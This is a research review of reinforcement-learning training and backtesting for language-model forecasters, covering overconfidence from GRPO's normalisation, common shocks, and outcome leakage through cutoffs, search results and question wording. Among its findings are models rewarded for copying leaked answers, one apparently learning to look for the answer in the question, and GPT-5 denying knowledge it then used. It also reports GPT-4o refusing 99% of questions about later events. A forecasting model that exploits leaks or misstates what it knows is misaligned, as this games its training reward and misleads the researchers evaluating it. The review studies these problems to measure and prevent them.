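The division by the standard deviation in standard GRPO can make a model give 0% or 100% to uncertain events even without a common shock. Such forecasts may be mistaken for a sign that the model has memorised a period. Lee and colleagues name extreme forecasts as a risk of training on outcomes for long enough and cite Turtel and colleagues, but in that work forecasts below 10% or above 90% were about five times as common with the division as without it. Both runs used the same questions from the same period, and therefore had the same shocks, so the difference must come mainly from the division.

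The effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. When the forecasts in a large group lie close together around p, the standard deviation of the rewards is proportional to 1 − p if the answer is yes and to p if it is no. Dividing by it gives yes answers a weight of s/(1 − p) and no answers a weight of (1 − s)/p. The forecast that training now favours therefore has the odds

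[s/(1 − s)] × [p/(1 − p)].

After heads, the first factor is 2, so a model that starts at even odds moves towards 2 to 1, or 67%. Training without the division would stop there. With the division, once the model's forecasts cluster around 67%, the target rises to 4 to 1 (80%), then 8 to 1 (89%) and 16 to 1 (94%). As the forecasts near certainty, the expected Brier score in a new period approaches 0.5.

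A shock that favours yes raises all the forecasts it affects, whereas the division raises forecasts for likely events and lowers forecasts for unlikely ones, producing extremes at both ends. Turtel and colleagues' run had extreme forecasts at both ends. For example, the model reasoned that Donald Trump was extremely unlikely to say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event, then gave a probability of 0.

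A model can overfit to a shock without making extreme forecasts. In the hidden-coin model, a forecaster that gives every question a probability of 2/3 is perfectly calibrated on questions from a heads period, however many there are. After tails, its calibration error is 33 percentage points.

### What tests on later questions can show

Most training runs have one test period, usually the months right after the training window. In the hidden-coin model, the flip for that period is heads half the time. When it is, the overfitted forecaster scores 0.222 on questions it has never seen, and with thousands of questions the ordinary error bar is tiny. This misleading success is even more likely if conditions persist from one period to the next.

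Chandak and colleagues' results are the best evidence against a severe effect. They trained OpenForecaster on questions up to April 2025, then tested it on 302 questions from different news outlets, dated May to August. It matched or beat much larger models on several measures. In a separate experiment with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy and Brier scores both kept improving as the researchers added training data.

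The whole test also falls after a large shift in conditions, the change of US administration in January 2025. About three quarters of the training window falls before it. A model that had learned mainly how politics worked under the previous president should have had trouble with American questions from the summer of 2025, though the last three months of the training window may have corrected some of this.

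Open-ended questions are also less affected by how one event happens to turn out. The answer is usually a person or a place, so the model can't absorb a general tendency towards yes. It can still learn facts from them, such as who runs which ministry or company. Some of those facts will be useful a few months later, and the model learns more of them as the data grow. Chandak and colleagues also give the model news from up to a month before each resolution, which should make remembered names less valuable. Steady improvement with more data is good evidence that the model learns something that lasts beyond April 2025, but it doesn't show how much of that is judgement rather than remembered facts.

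There was no notable difference between training in order of resolution and training in random order. In random order, the model often learns later events before it forecasts earlier ones, so serious leakage between training questions should have made its forecasts on new questions worse. Those forecasts apparently weren't worse, which is some evidence against serious leakage of facts. But the comparison can't detect the effect of a common shock, because both versions trained on the same sixteen months.

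The trained models also beat their original versions in each of the four test months. But the months were consecutive, and the last had only 47 questions. The researchers chose among designs using a validation set from July 2025, which falls within the test period. Its questions came from another newspaper, but they covered a month with the same world events as the July test questions.

Two other groups report similar gains. Turtel and colleagues found in *Future-as-Label* that training on outcomes improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches the web for itself, using a single pass over about 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and its searches per rollout fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 questions, it scored a Brier of 0.254 against 0.256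 for Claude Opus 4.5. That lead is negligible, and on the usual scale a constant forecast of 50% would have beaten both. The change in how the model searches is more interesting, because a habit of gathering evidence could carry over to questions from a different period.

### Noisy outcomes in Levy's experiments

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 to isolate the effect of random outcomes. He treated each answer as a percentage, drew a yes or no with that probability, and rewarded a small model according to how close its answer was to 100 for a yes or 0 for a no. In one run, the model learned almost as well as it did with the true answers. In another, which differed only in the random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

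Over several runs, the model trained on random outcomes got about 65% of the problems right after 512 examples. The model rewarded only for format got about 67.5%, and the one trained on the true answers got 75%. Levy's draws were independent, so ordinary noise alone made training unreliable at this size. A common shock would add another source of variation that more examples from the same period could not reduce.

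Levy's early attempt to train on real outcomes ended with the models giving 50% to every question. They had failed to learn, rather than absorbing a trend. Levy thought the outcomes were too noisy for training on this scale. In a note added in October 2026, he wrote that he had kept the division by the standard deviation and that this weakened his results on outcomes.

Levy had more success when he rewarded small models for matching the prices of 512 Polymarket questions. He used the last 128 questions of the single training pass as the validation set. He now regrets not separating training and validation in time, although in his experience it makes no difference to the results. Moving the validation set a few weeks later would also do little to remove the influence of a common shock that lasts for months.

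Levy's later runs used a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, with search tools restricted by date. He trained it on actual outcomes and tested it on 100 random questions from a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026. Nearly all the training questions had resolved before the tournament's questions opened. The scores kept improving as he spent more on training, and the model overtook larger commercial ones. One version won a few hundred dollars in live competitions in March.

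These runs are strong evidence that training on outcomes teaches a model something useful about later questions. The size of the benefit is less certain. If the scores vary as much as those in Turtel and colleagues' test, 100 independent questions give a margin of error of about 0.045 on a Brier score. These 100 questions came from one season, so they may not be independent, and the margin may be larger. Levy also improved the tools and changed the training questions between runs, so the gains don't come from additional training alone.

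A small live test had the opposite result on yes-or-no questions. In autumn 2025, a developer trained OpenAI's o4-mini on 344 forecasting questions and entered it in a month-long Metaculus tournament against a simpler bot built on the untrained model. On the 26 yes-or-no questions, the trained bot averaged −0.7 points and the simpler one +2.4, where zero is the score for uninformed guessing. On nine numerical questions, the trained bot led by 14.6 to 9.3.

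The trained bot lost 62 points on a single question, which was whether other forecasters would raise their estimate that a US tax credit would require domestic materials. The bot found several law firms confirming the requirement and gave a probability of 74%, but the other forecasters didn't raise their estimate in time. With so few questions, one mistake like this can determine which bot scores higher. The two bots also used different software to gather and combine information, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training and even weaker evidence about common shocks.

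### A test across three periods

The closest thing to a test across periods comes from finance. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3,807 forecasts of individual US share prices with decision dates from 2011 to 2023. Those years include booms, a pandemic and several market falls, so the training data cover many more market conditions than a few months of Polymarket questions do. They tested the models on three successive periods, with decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction of the price wrong and up to 100 if it got both the direction and the size right.

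The trained models' scores fell by only two or three points from the first test period to the last. The larger model averaged 54.7 across the three periods, up from 27.4 before training. Most of the gain came from imitating worked examples, and reinforcement learning added 8.4 points.

Part of the improvement could come from simply correcting the size of the forecasts. The smaller model's original forecasts were far too close to zero, and multiplying them all by the best constant raised its score from 24.0 to 31.6. Full training raised it to 47.0. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the trained model's forecasts among shares with the same time horizon, the score dropped to 28.3, so the model had learned something about individual cases beyond a general level. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for event forecasting, because a simple correction applied after the forecast can do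 better than training.

The models may still have learned how often prices rose during the training period. One model predicted a rise in 76% of cases before training and 55% afterwards, and the other went from 72% to 54%. Prices rose in 54% of the training cases and 51% of the test cases, so the trained models predicted rises about as often as they occurred in the training data. This may be a coincidence, or it may come from the worked examples, whose author could see the correct answers. In any case, the training and test rates differ by only three percentage points, which is too little to do much damage. Training a model only on data from a strong bull market would better test whether models learn this rate.

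The selection of test cases is a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. This removes many of the cases in which an unexpected event overturned the evidence, which are the cases a common shock would produce. In the last period, 130 of 412 candidates passed the selection. On all 412, the larger model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, still the best of those tested. The smaller model's score fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the 28.3 of a rule that expects recent price trends to continue. The researchers scored all the candidates only for the last period, so we don't know how stable the models would have been across all three periods without the selection.

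Guo and colleagues also varied only the test period. A researcher could measure what a shock does to training by training copies of one model on two periods with different conditions, then testing both copies on new questions from each kind of period. No published study seems to have done this. In the hidden-coin model, the copy trained on a heads period would score 0.222 on questions from a new heads period, and the copy trained on a tails period would score 0.333. On questions from a new tails period, the scores would be reversed.

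Even for a weak coin, with chances of 45% and 55%, the two copies would differ by 0.01 on each test. With a thousand questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.003. Levy's mathematics experiment suggests that the researcher would need several training runs for each period, because random draws alone can change the results considerably.

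## How does knowledge of the outcome enter a test on past events?

A backtest, a test on events that have already resolved, measures forecasting only if the forecaster has no access to the outcomes. An outcome can be in the model's training data or in the articles it reads, and the choice and wording of the questions can also reveal it. Unlike a common shock, such a leak can affect a single question, and adding questions from other periods doesn't remove it.

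### What the model already knows

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) sorts questions by whether they resolve before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. An inaccurate cutoff date would put some questions in the wrong group.

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to help researchers separate training data from test data. The date may describe only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Later stages can add newer material, such as users' preferences between answers. The standing instructions a company gives its chatbot can also contain news. For example, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

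Paleka and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on 8 November. However, Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm that this was a leak. The press had discussed a possible visit in October, and the model may have guessed the most likely date.

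A more systematic approach is to ask a model about dated news events and look for sudden drops in its score. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,713 questions covering 2021 to 2025. The table compares some of its results with the cutoff dates that developers give and the dates in the models' own answers.

| Model | Maker's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
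|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Several models' scores drop more than once as the events get more recent. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may come from separate stages of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to contain some information about the seven months after its stated cutoff, which is worrying for a backtest.

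The agreement for GPT-4o is less reassuring than it looks because the model refused to answer 99% of the questions about later events. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately, since a model may refuse questions about events after its stated cutoff even if its training data covered them. GPT-4o's responses also denied knowledge of the Biden–Xi meeting until the researchers changed the model's instructions.

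Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, avoided refusals by making models choose among several answers. Their 2,226 questions concern US share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. On the harder questions, where repeating the previous month's number fails, GPT-5 was right 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Yet it claimed to know only 38% of the answers in the full set. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51.

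Telling a model to forget doesn't work either. When Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, the proportion of answers it claimed to know already fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested similar instructions on nine models and 470 Metaculus questions and found that they also failed. The problem extends beyond share prices. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* found signs of later knowledge when models predicted election winners from the candidates' biographies.

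In Qian and colleagues' tests, models' knowledge mostly ended by their stated cutoffs. Llama 3.3's accuracy on financial facts fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. But Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model had information about news events until September 2023. A model's actual cutoff therefore depends on the subject, and a test on closing prices could fail to detect that the model has information about who won an election.

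### What the search returns

Many backtests let the forecaster search the web and rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the as-of date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with about 100 pages per question. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page containing major information from after the as-of date, and 41% had at least one page that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

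A question counts as affected if any of its roughly 100 pages leaks information about the outcome, so a forecaster that reads only five pages would find fewer leaks. A language model graded the pages. It agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were by one grade.

One question, with an as-of date in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile launches first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text was unchanged, but the page displayed a link to related news about a launch in December 2023.

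Checking the date printed on a page would not have caught every leak. A page about NATO gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Pages can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so a reader could tell that there had been none by 2024.

Pages found for older questions are more likely to contain later information, because they have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 did, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Forecasting models usually train on recent questions, which reduces the problem, but 27% is still a lot.

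Even if every page with later information is removed, the ranking of search results can still reveal the outcome, because a present-day search engine ranks the older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a year before the pandemic that made it famous. A search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022 returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary pages about the date and didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815.

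The dates on these pages may be correct, so a filter for later facts has nothing to remove. A forecaster can still learn from the pages which institute or date will matter. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect this leak but have not proven it, since nobody can rerun the search on Google as it was in 2018.

Databases can also reveal the outcome when they replace original figures with revised ones. In 2002, the energy company Enron substantially revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data services no longer show the original figures. A model that forecasts Enron's future from its "2000 earnings" may be using numbers that investors saw only after the company had collapsed.

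### Which questions enter the dataset

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 might include this question because it had already resolved. But the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that knows when the researcher built the dataset can work out the answer without any information about her health.

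Questions about whether something will happen before a distant deadline have the opposite bias. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 questions about events that may occur before 2036. Of these events, 30 will occur by the deadline, including ten that already have. Those ten questions have resolved yes, and the researcher leaves out the other 90 because they are still open. A forecaster that gives each question the correct 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 on the ten that remain, while one that always says 100% gets a perfect 0. Over all 100 questions, the first forecaster would score 0.21 and the second 0.70.

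Paleka and colleagues found questions in two published datasets that could be answered without forecasting. In the dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, which gave away the answer. For example, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 could only have resolved already if the answer was yes. In the dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the resolution date made at least 10% of the questions trivial.

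### How the question is written

When a language model writes questions from news articles, the wording can give away the answer. News mostly reports things that happened, so the answer to a question about a strange and specific event is usually yes. A dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

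Paleka and colleagues measured how much such wording reveals by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and testing it on later ones. DeBERTa had no access to news and was too old to know the outcomes. It correctly answered up to 80% of Dai and colleagues' questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Paleka and colleagues then wrote new questions by the same method with a more recent model and better instructions, and DeBERTa still answered 55% correctly.

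DeBERTa scored 55% on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, a similar site that uses play money. Guessing gives 50%, so questions that people write before the event contain far fewer clues to the outcome. Part of DeBERTa's success could be legitimate, since earlier questions show how often certain kinds of events happen, but it's hard to see how this alone would produce 80% on questions with four options.

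Questions written from news articles also miss some outcomes. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model that turns articles into questions is unlikely to generate one about the company's revenue later that year. That would have been a good question in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

A question's recorded resolution date can also be later than the day its answer became known. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a race in Monaco whose result was reported the day before the recorded date, when the forecaster was still allowed to read the news. Articles about events that happened weeks earlier cause the same problem. When building their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a second model with web search to find when each answer first became known. At least a fifth of their candidate questions failed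 this check.

### Why leaks do more harm in training

A leak in a test produces a misleading score but leaves the model unchanged. In training, the reward also makes the model more likely to look for leaks. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 60% and the model samples four rollouts. Three of them weigh the evidence and forecast 0.6. The fourth finds the outcome in a sidebar and forecasts 0.99 if the answer is yes or 0.01 if it is no. With the simple version of GRPO, the advantages are:

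| Rollout | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence, forecasts 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Finds the leaked answer | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

When the outcome leaks, training discourages the forecast that the rest of the evidence supports, whichever way the event turns out. An overconfident forecast made without a leak is sometimes wrong and is then penalized heavily, so training on a large and varied set of questions corrects overconfidence. But a forecast copied from a leak is always rewarded, so more questions strengthen the habit of copying. Live questions have no leaks, so the model has to weigh evidence, which it has practiced less.

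Knowledge of the outcome can also enter without a search tool. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, describes a cricket-betting task in which the bets won 61.8% of the time, while a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%. The difference is consistent with the model remembering results from pretraining. Leaks are common in other kinds of training too. In the same project, 60 training environments showed the model some form of the correct answer, most often in feedback or error messages.

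Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions not to give away the answers, but over 40% of the questions that passed the first rounds of selection contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote those passages or rejected the question, which dealt with about 90% of these cases, and a simple text search caught the rest.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three versions of the data with identical settings:

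| Training questions | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
| 30,000 without any filtering | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 after removal of leaked answers | Better |
| 10,000 after all filters | Better still, with a third of the data |

Chandak and colleagues suggest that the first copy may have learned to look for the answer in the question. This is the most likely explanation, although they didn't examine the copy's reasoning. They could see the harm because they had removed leaks from the validation questions. If the leaks had remained, the first copy could well have appeared to be the best forecaster of the three.

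Removing the leaks reduced the number of questions by only about 4%, from 157,260 to 150,500, because the second model could repair most of the leaky questions. The full set of filters discarded over 90% of the original 745,000 questions, but mainly for other reasons, such as numerical answers or answers that the article didn't clearly support.

### What the defences cost

The simplest way to guard against a model already knowing the outcomes is to use its release date as the cutoff. This works unless the maker changes the model later. The maker can't change a downloaded copy, but changes are harder to rule out for a model that users access over the internet. Afifi and colleagues used only questions whose as-of dates and resolutions both came after their base model's release.

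A researcher who uses only questions from after a model's release loses all the questions between its stated cutoff and its release. That gap was four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and thirteen months for gpt-oss-120b.

Chandak and colleagues applied the rule to their test questions but not to all their training questions, some of which resolved more than a year before their base model came out. The base model's own training data may therefore have included some of those outcomes. They considered this acceptable in training, and the model improved on later questions, but some of its reward may have come from recalling outcomes.

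Another option is to use a model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested several such models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models did little better than guessing on the financial facts, even for years that their training data covered, so they are too weak to replace a modern forecaster.

Chandak and colleagues retrieved articles from a frozen archive of monthly news snapshots that nobody edits afterwards. This prevents updated pages and new sidebars from revealing the outcome. But the archive lacks Reuters and the Associated Press, which have blocked the collection of their articles. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, note that a fixed collection also limits a forecaster's research to material gathered in advance, while testing on live questions requires waiting for the events.

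Even when the set of articles is frozen, knowledge of the outcome can enter through the model that ranks them, if that model was trained on later text. The model that selects articles for Chandak and colleagues' forecaster belongs to the same 2025 family as the forecaster, so it is newer than most of the training questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest an older model or plain word matching instead, but both would probably find articles that are less relevant.

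Chandak and colleagues also stop retrieval one month before each question resolves. This partly protects against late reports and wrong dates, and the retrieved articles still improved accuracy by 9 to 18%. But it also leaves news from the final weeks, which is often the most informative, out of training.

Researchers who want to keep live search can filter its results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter with a language model that checks the text for information from after the as-of date. It also cuts off data series at that date and blocks the websites that publish the resolutions.

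In Ma and colleagues' similar system, only 40 to 43% of the search results passed the content filter, and an audit found that 1.37% of those still contained later facts. If these leaks were evenly spread, a forecaster that reads eight results per question would see at least one later fact on about a tenth of its questions, though not every later fact gives away the answer.

Scores were 13 to 16 points lower on a 100-point scale with the content filter than with the date filter alone. Some of this drop must come from removing leaked answers, but the filter also removes published schedules and speculation about the future, which a forecaster is entitled to read. The drop therefore doesn't measure leakage alone.

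A strict filter can leave a model badly informed. In one of Afifi and colleagues' examples, the model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected a Wikipedia article on the nuclear deal and a page about American elections, perhaps correctly, since both could have changed after the as-of date. Without them, the model considered what Trump might do if he won the 2024 election. It gave a 20% chance of a meeting, and the answer was no.

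Afifi and colleagues explain that the trained model searches less partly because it stops repeating searches after empty or filtered results. Some of the apparent improvement in its research habits may therefore be an adaptation to the filter and would help little in live forecasting, where no results are blocked.

When selecting questions, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only those for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. In a 2025 test, this rule would exclude the Queen Elizabeth question and any question with a deadline in 2036. Turtel and colleagues applied a version of the rule to their test set but not to their training questions, so training would reward a model for habitually answering yes to questions with distant deadlines.

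Applying the rule to training as well would remove most long-range questions, because the time between a model's cutoff and the present is short. The model would then train mainly on events a few weeks or months away, and Paleka and colleagues warn that success on those may not carry over to longer forecasts.

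## How much does look-ahead leakage raise scores, and can it be measured?

A model may do well on a past question because it reasons well, because it knows a lot about that period, or because it has read how the question turned out. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie call these skill, recency and leakage. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the model's cutoff. A model with a November 2023 cutoff knows more about who runs each ministry in December 2023 than in 2025, which helps it forecast events it has never read about. Recency and leakage are hard to separate because both change around the cutoff.

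### What a partial memory is worth

Let h be the honest forecast, the one a model would give using only legitimate information, and let y be the outcome. Suppose leaked knowledge pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The remaining distance to the outcome is then (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². The improvement is

w(2 − w) × (h − y)².

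The table shows what this means when the honest forecast is 0.30 and the event happens.

| Pull w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.123 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 100% |

A model that moves its forecast halfway to the outcome gets three quarters of the Brier score improvement it would get from knowing the answer. In general, moving a fraction w of the way earns w(2 − w) of the full gain, so the first tenth of the move earns 19% and the last tenth earns 1%. If the negative Brier score is the reward, training therefore reinforces the first trace of recall most. With a logarithmic reward, the first tenth earns even more when the outcome seemed unlikely, such as 28% of the full gain if the model would have given the outcome a 10%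 chance without leakage.

This follows from the formula, and nobody seems to have measured it during training. A rollout that finds good evidence earns the same reward as one that recalls the outcome if both move the forecast the same distance, so we can't tell them apart from the reward alone. The shape of the curve also depends on scoring by squared error. For programming tasks that a model either passes or fails, Zhang and Stadie show that the gain grows in proportion to w.

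The size of the gain also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without leakage. Moving halfway to the outcome improves the score by 0.68 if the model would otherwise have given 5% to an event that happens, but by only 0.002 if it would have given 95%. The model must also have absorbed the leaked information, which is more likely when many articles covered the event. Leakage should therefore raise scores most on surprising, heavily reported events, such as pandemics, market crashes and election upsets. These are also common shocks, so a leaky backtest may reward recall most on groups of questions that contain little independent evidence.

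A forecaster can know about a shock without knowing each answer. In the hidden-coin model, a forecaster that knows the coin landed heads forecasts 2/3 on every question instead of 1/2. This improves its Brier score by 0.139 on the two thirds of questions that resolve yes and worsens it by 0.194 on the rest, for an average gain of 1/36, or 0.028. The formula above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that leaked knowledge always moves a forecast towards the outcome.

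Zhang and Stadie also show more generally that an ideal forecaster's gain from leaked information equals the variance of the resulting change in its forecast. Here the change is +1/6 after heads and −1/6 after tails, so the variance is 1/36. A forecaster with partial knowledge that moves only halfway, to 7/12 after heads and 5/12 after tails, still gets three quarters of that gain.

### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

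Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier questions, they suspect that its training data included the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on questions whose outcomes should not have been in the training data. They started with 1,646 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites in *ForecastBench*'s archive, which resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, then compared its scores on the earlier and later halves. To account for question difficulty, they measured how much better the model's Brier score was than the crowd's.

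Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A researcher using the usual check would have wrongly attributed these differences to leakage. They are about twice the 0.025 improvement that Turtel and colleagues' best version gained from training.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but its questions covered just March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant, so the gap depended on the length of the test period. They attribute this to recency, although a gradual change in the kinds of questions could have a similar effect, and the check gives the wrong answer in either case.

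They also treat the shared test period as evidence that the stated cutoffs are accurate. This evidence is weaker, because the comparison could detect only training data from March 2026 or later. For GPT-5.5, the longer test period added only January and February, so a true cutoff two months later than stated could also explain its gap.

More questions would not solve the problem. Let m be a model's average Brier score on questions that resolved before its cutoff, and let m₀ be the score it would have had without leakage. The inflation is

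B = m₀ − m.

A backtest measures m but not m₀. If leakage does not worsen the average score, m₀ is at least m, and no Brier score can exceed 1. So

0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m.

Zhang and Stadie prove that every value in this range is compatible with the same forecasts and outcomes. In their full version, the scores depend on a question's difficulty x and on the time g between the cutoff and the resolution, which is negative before the cutoff:

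m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g), with L ≥ 0 for g < 0 and L = 0 for g ≥ 0.

Leakage L is zero for questions after the cutoff, so the measured Brier score equals m₀, the score without leakage. For earlier questions, only the difference m₀ − L can be measured, so a low score could come from a good forecaster without leakage or a poor one with a lot of it.

Suppose the measured score is 0.15. Leakage could have improved it by anything from 0 to 0.85. If we assume that the model without leakage would do no worse than always forecasting 50%, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.10, but a researcher still couldn't tell whether the model forecasts well or has no skill. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and remembered outcomes may have made up the difference.

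### A jump at the cutoff or a clean comparison

To narrow the range further, a researcher needs information from outside the backtest. The first of Zhang and Stadie's two estimators uses a known cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If so, a sudden increase in the Brier score at that date measures leakage:

jump = (score just after the cutoff) − (score just before it).

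If questions of similar difficulty score 0.16 in the last days before the cutoff and 0.20 in the first days after it, the inflation at that point is 0.04. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The method requires a sharp and accurately dated cutoff, but *LLMLagBench* showed that some models have several drops, years apart. The jump can also understate leakage, because articles about events just before the cutoff may not have reached the training data yet, and some questions that resolve just after it were already decided in practice. The estimate applies only at the cutoff, so correcting a whole backtest would require guessing what scores in earlier months would have been without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on programming problems, the implied correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102, depending on the curve they fitted.

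The second estimator compares the model with another that cannot know the outcomes, such as an older one whose cutoff precedes all the questions. For each model, the researcher calculates how much the Brier score changes from the earlier to the later questions, then subtracts one change from the other:

B = (change for the tested model) − (change for the clean model).

Suppose the tested model's score worsens from 0.15 on the earlier questions to 0.21 on the later ones, while the clean model's worsens from 0.19 to 0.22. The changes are 0.06 and 0.03, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the inflation is 0.03, and the tested model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.18.

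The method assumes that, without leakage, the two models' scores would change by the same amount over time, even if one model is a better forecaster overall. If the clean model is weak and gains little from recent knowledge, its scores will barely decline, and the method will count the stronger model's normal decline as leakage. Researchers can check whether the two models' scores move in parallel on later questions, but not on earlier ones, where leakage may affect the tested model's scores.

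Zhang and Stadie also tried rewording each question several times and checking whether the average forecast systematically fell short of the outcome. If a model has only partly memorized an answer, its forecast moves toward the outcome but not far enough. This test can reveal partial recall but can't measure how much there is, and it can't detect a perfectly memorized answer because that leaves no error. On real models, the result also depended on how they corrected for overconfidence.

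### Planting leaks on purpose

To test the estimators, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model, on the same 95 million tokens of text, plus news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One model trained on documents that stated the outcomes and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both gained recent knowledge but only the first learned the answers. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each of the 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document.

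One exposure to an outcome in training improved the Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the clean copy. Sixteen exposures improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Scores did not improve on questions with no documents. A single mention of an outcome in the training data can therefore have a measurable effect, at least when the training is as brief and focused as this.

The gain at 64 copies ranged from 0.010 on the fifth of questions that the clean copy forecast best to 0.128 on the fifth it forecast worst. Multiplying the honest error by w(2 − w) predicted the gain fairly well for most of these groups but overestimated it for the hardest questions. The model's forecasts moved only about 16% of the way to the outcome on the hardest questions, compared with about half on the three easiest groups.

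This result supports the idea that leakage helps most on surprising events, but less strongly than it appears to. Sorting questions by the clean copy's errors puts its unluckiest forecasts in the last group, which makes the other copy look better by comparison. When Zhang and Stadie instead sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the least to the most uncertain third. This doesn't refute the idea, because uncertain events aren't the same as surprising ones. The experiment also assigned documents at random, whereas real shocks receive far more coverage than ordinary events, so whether common shocks leak most is still untested.

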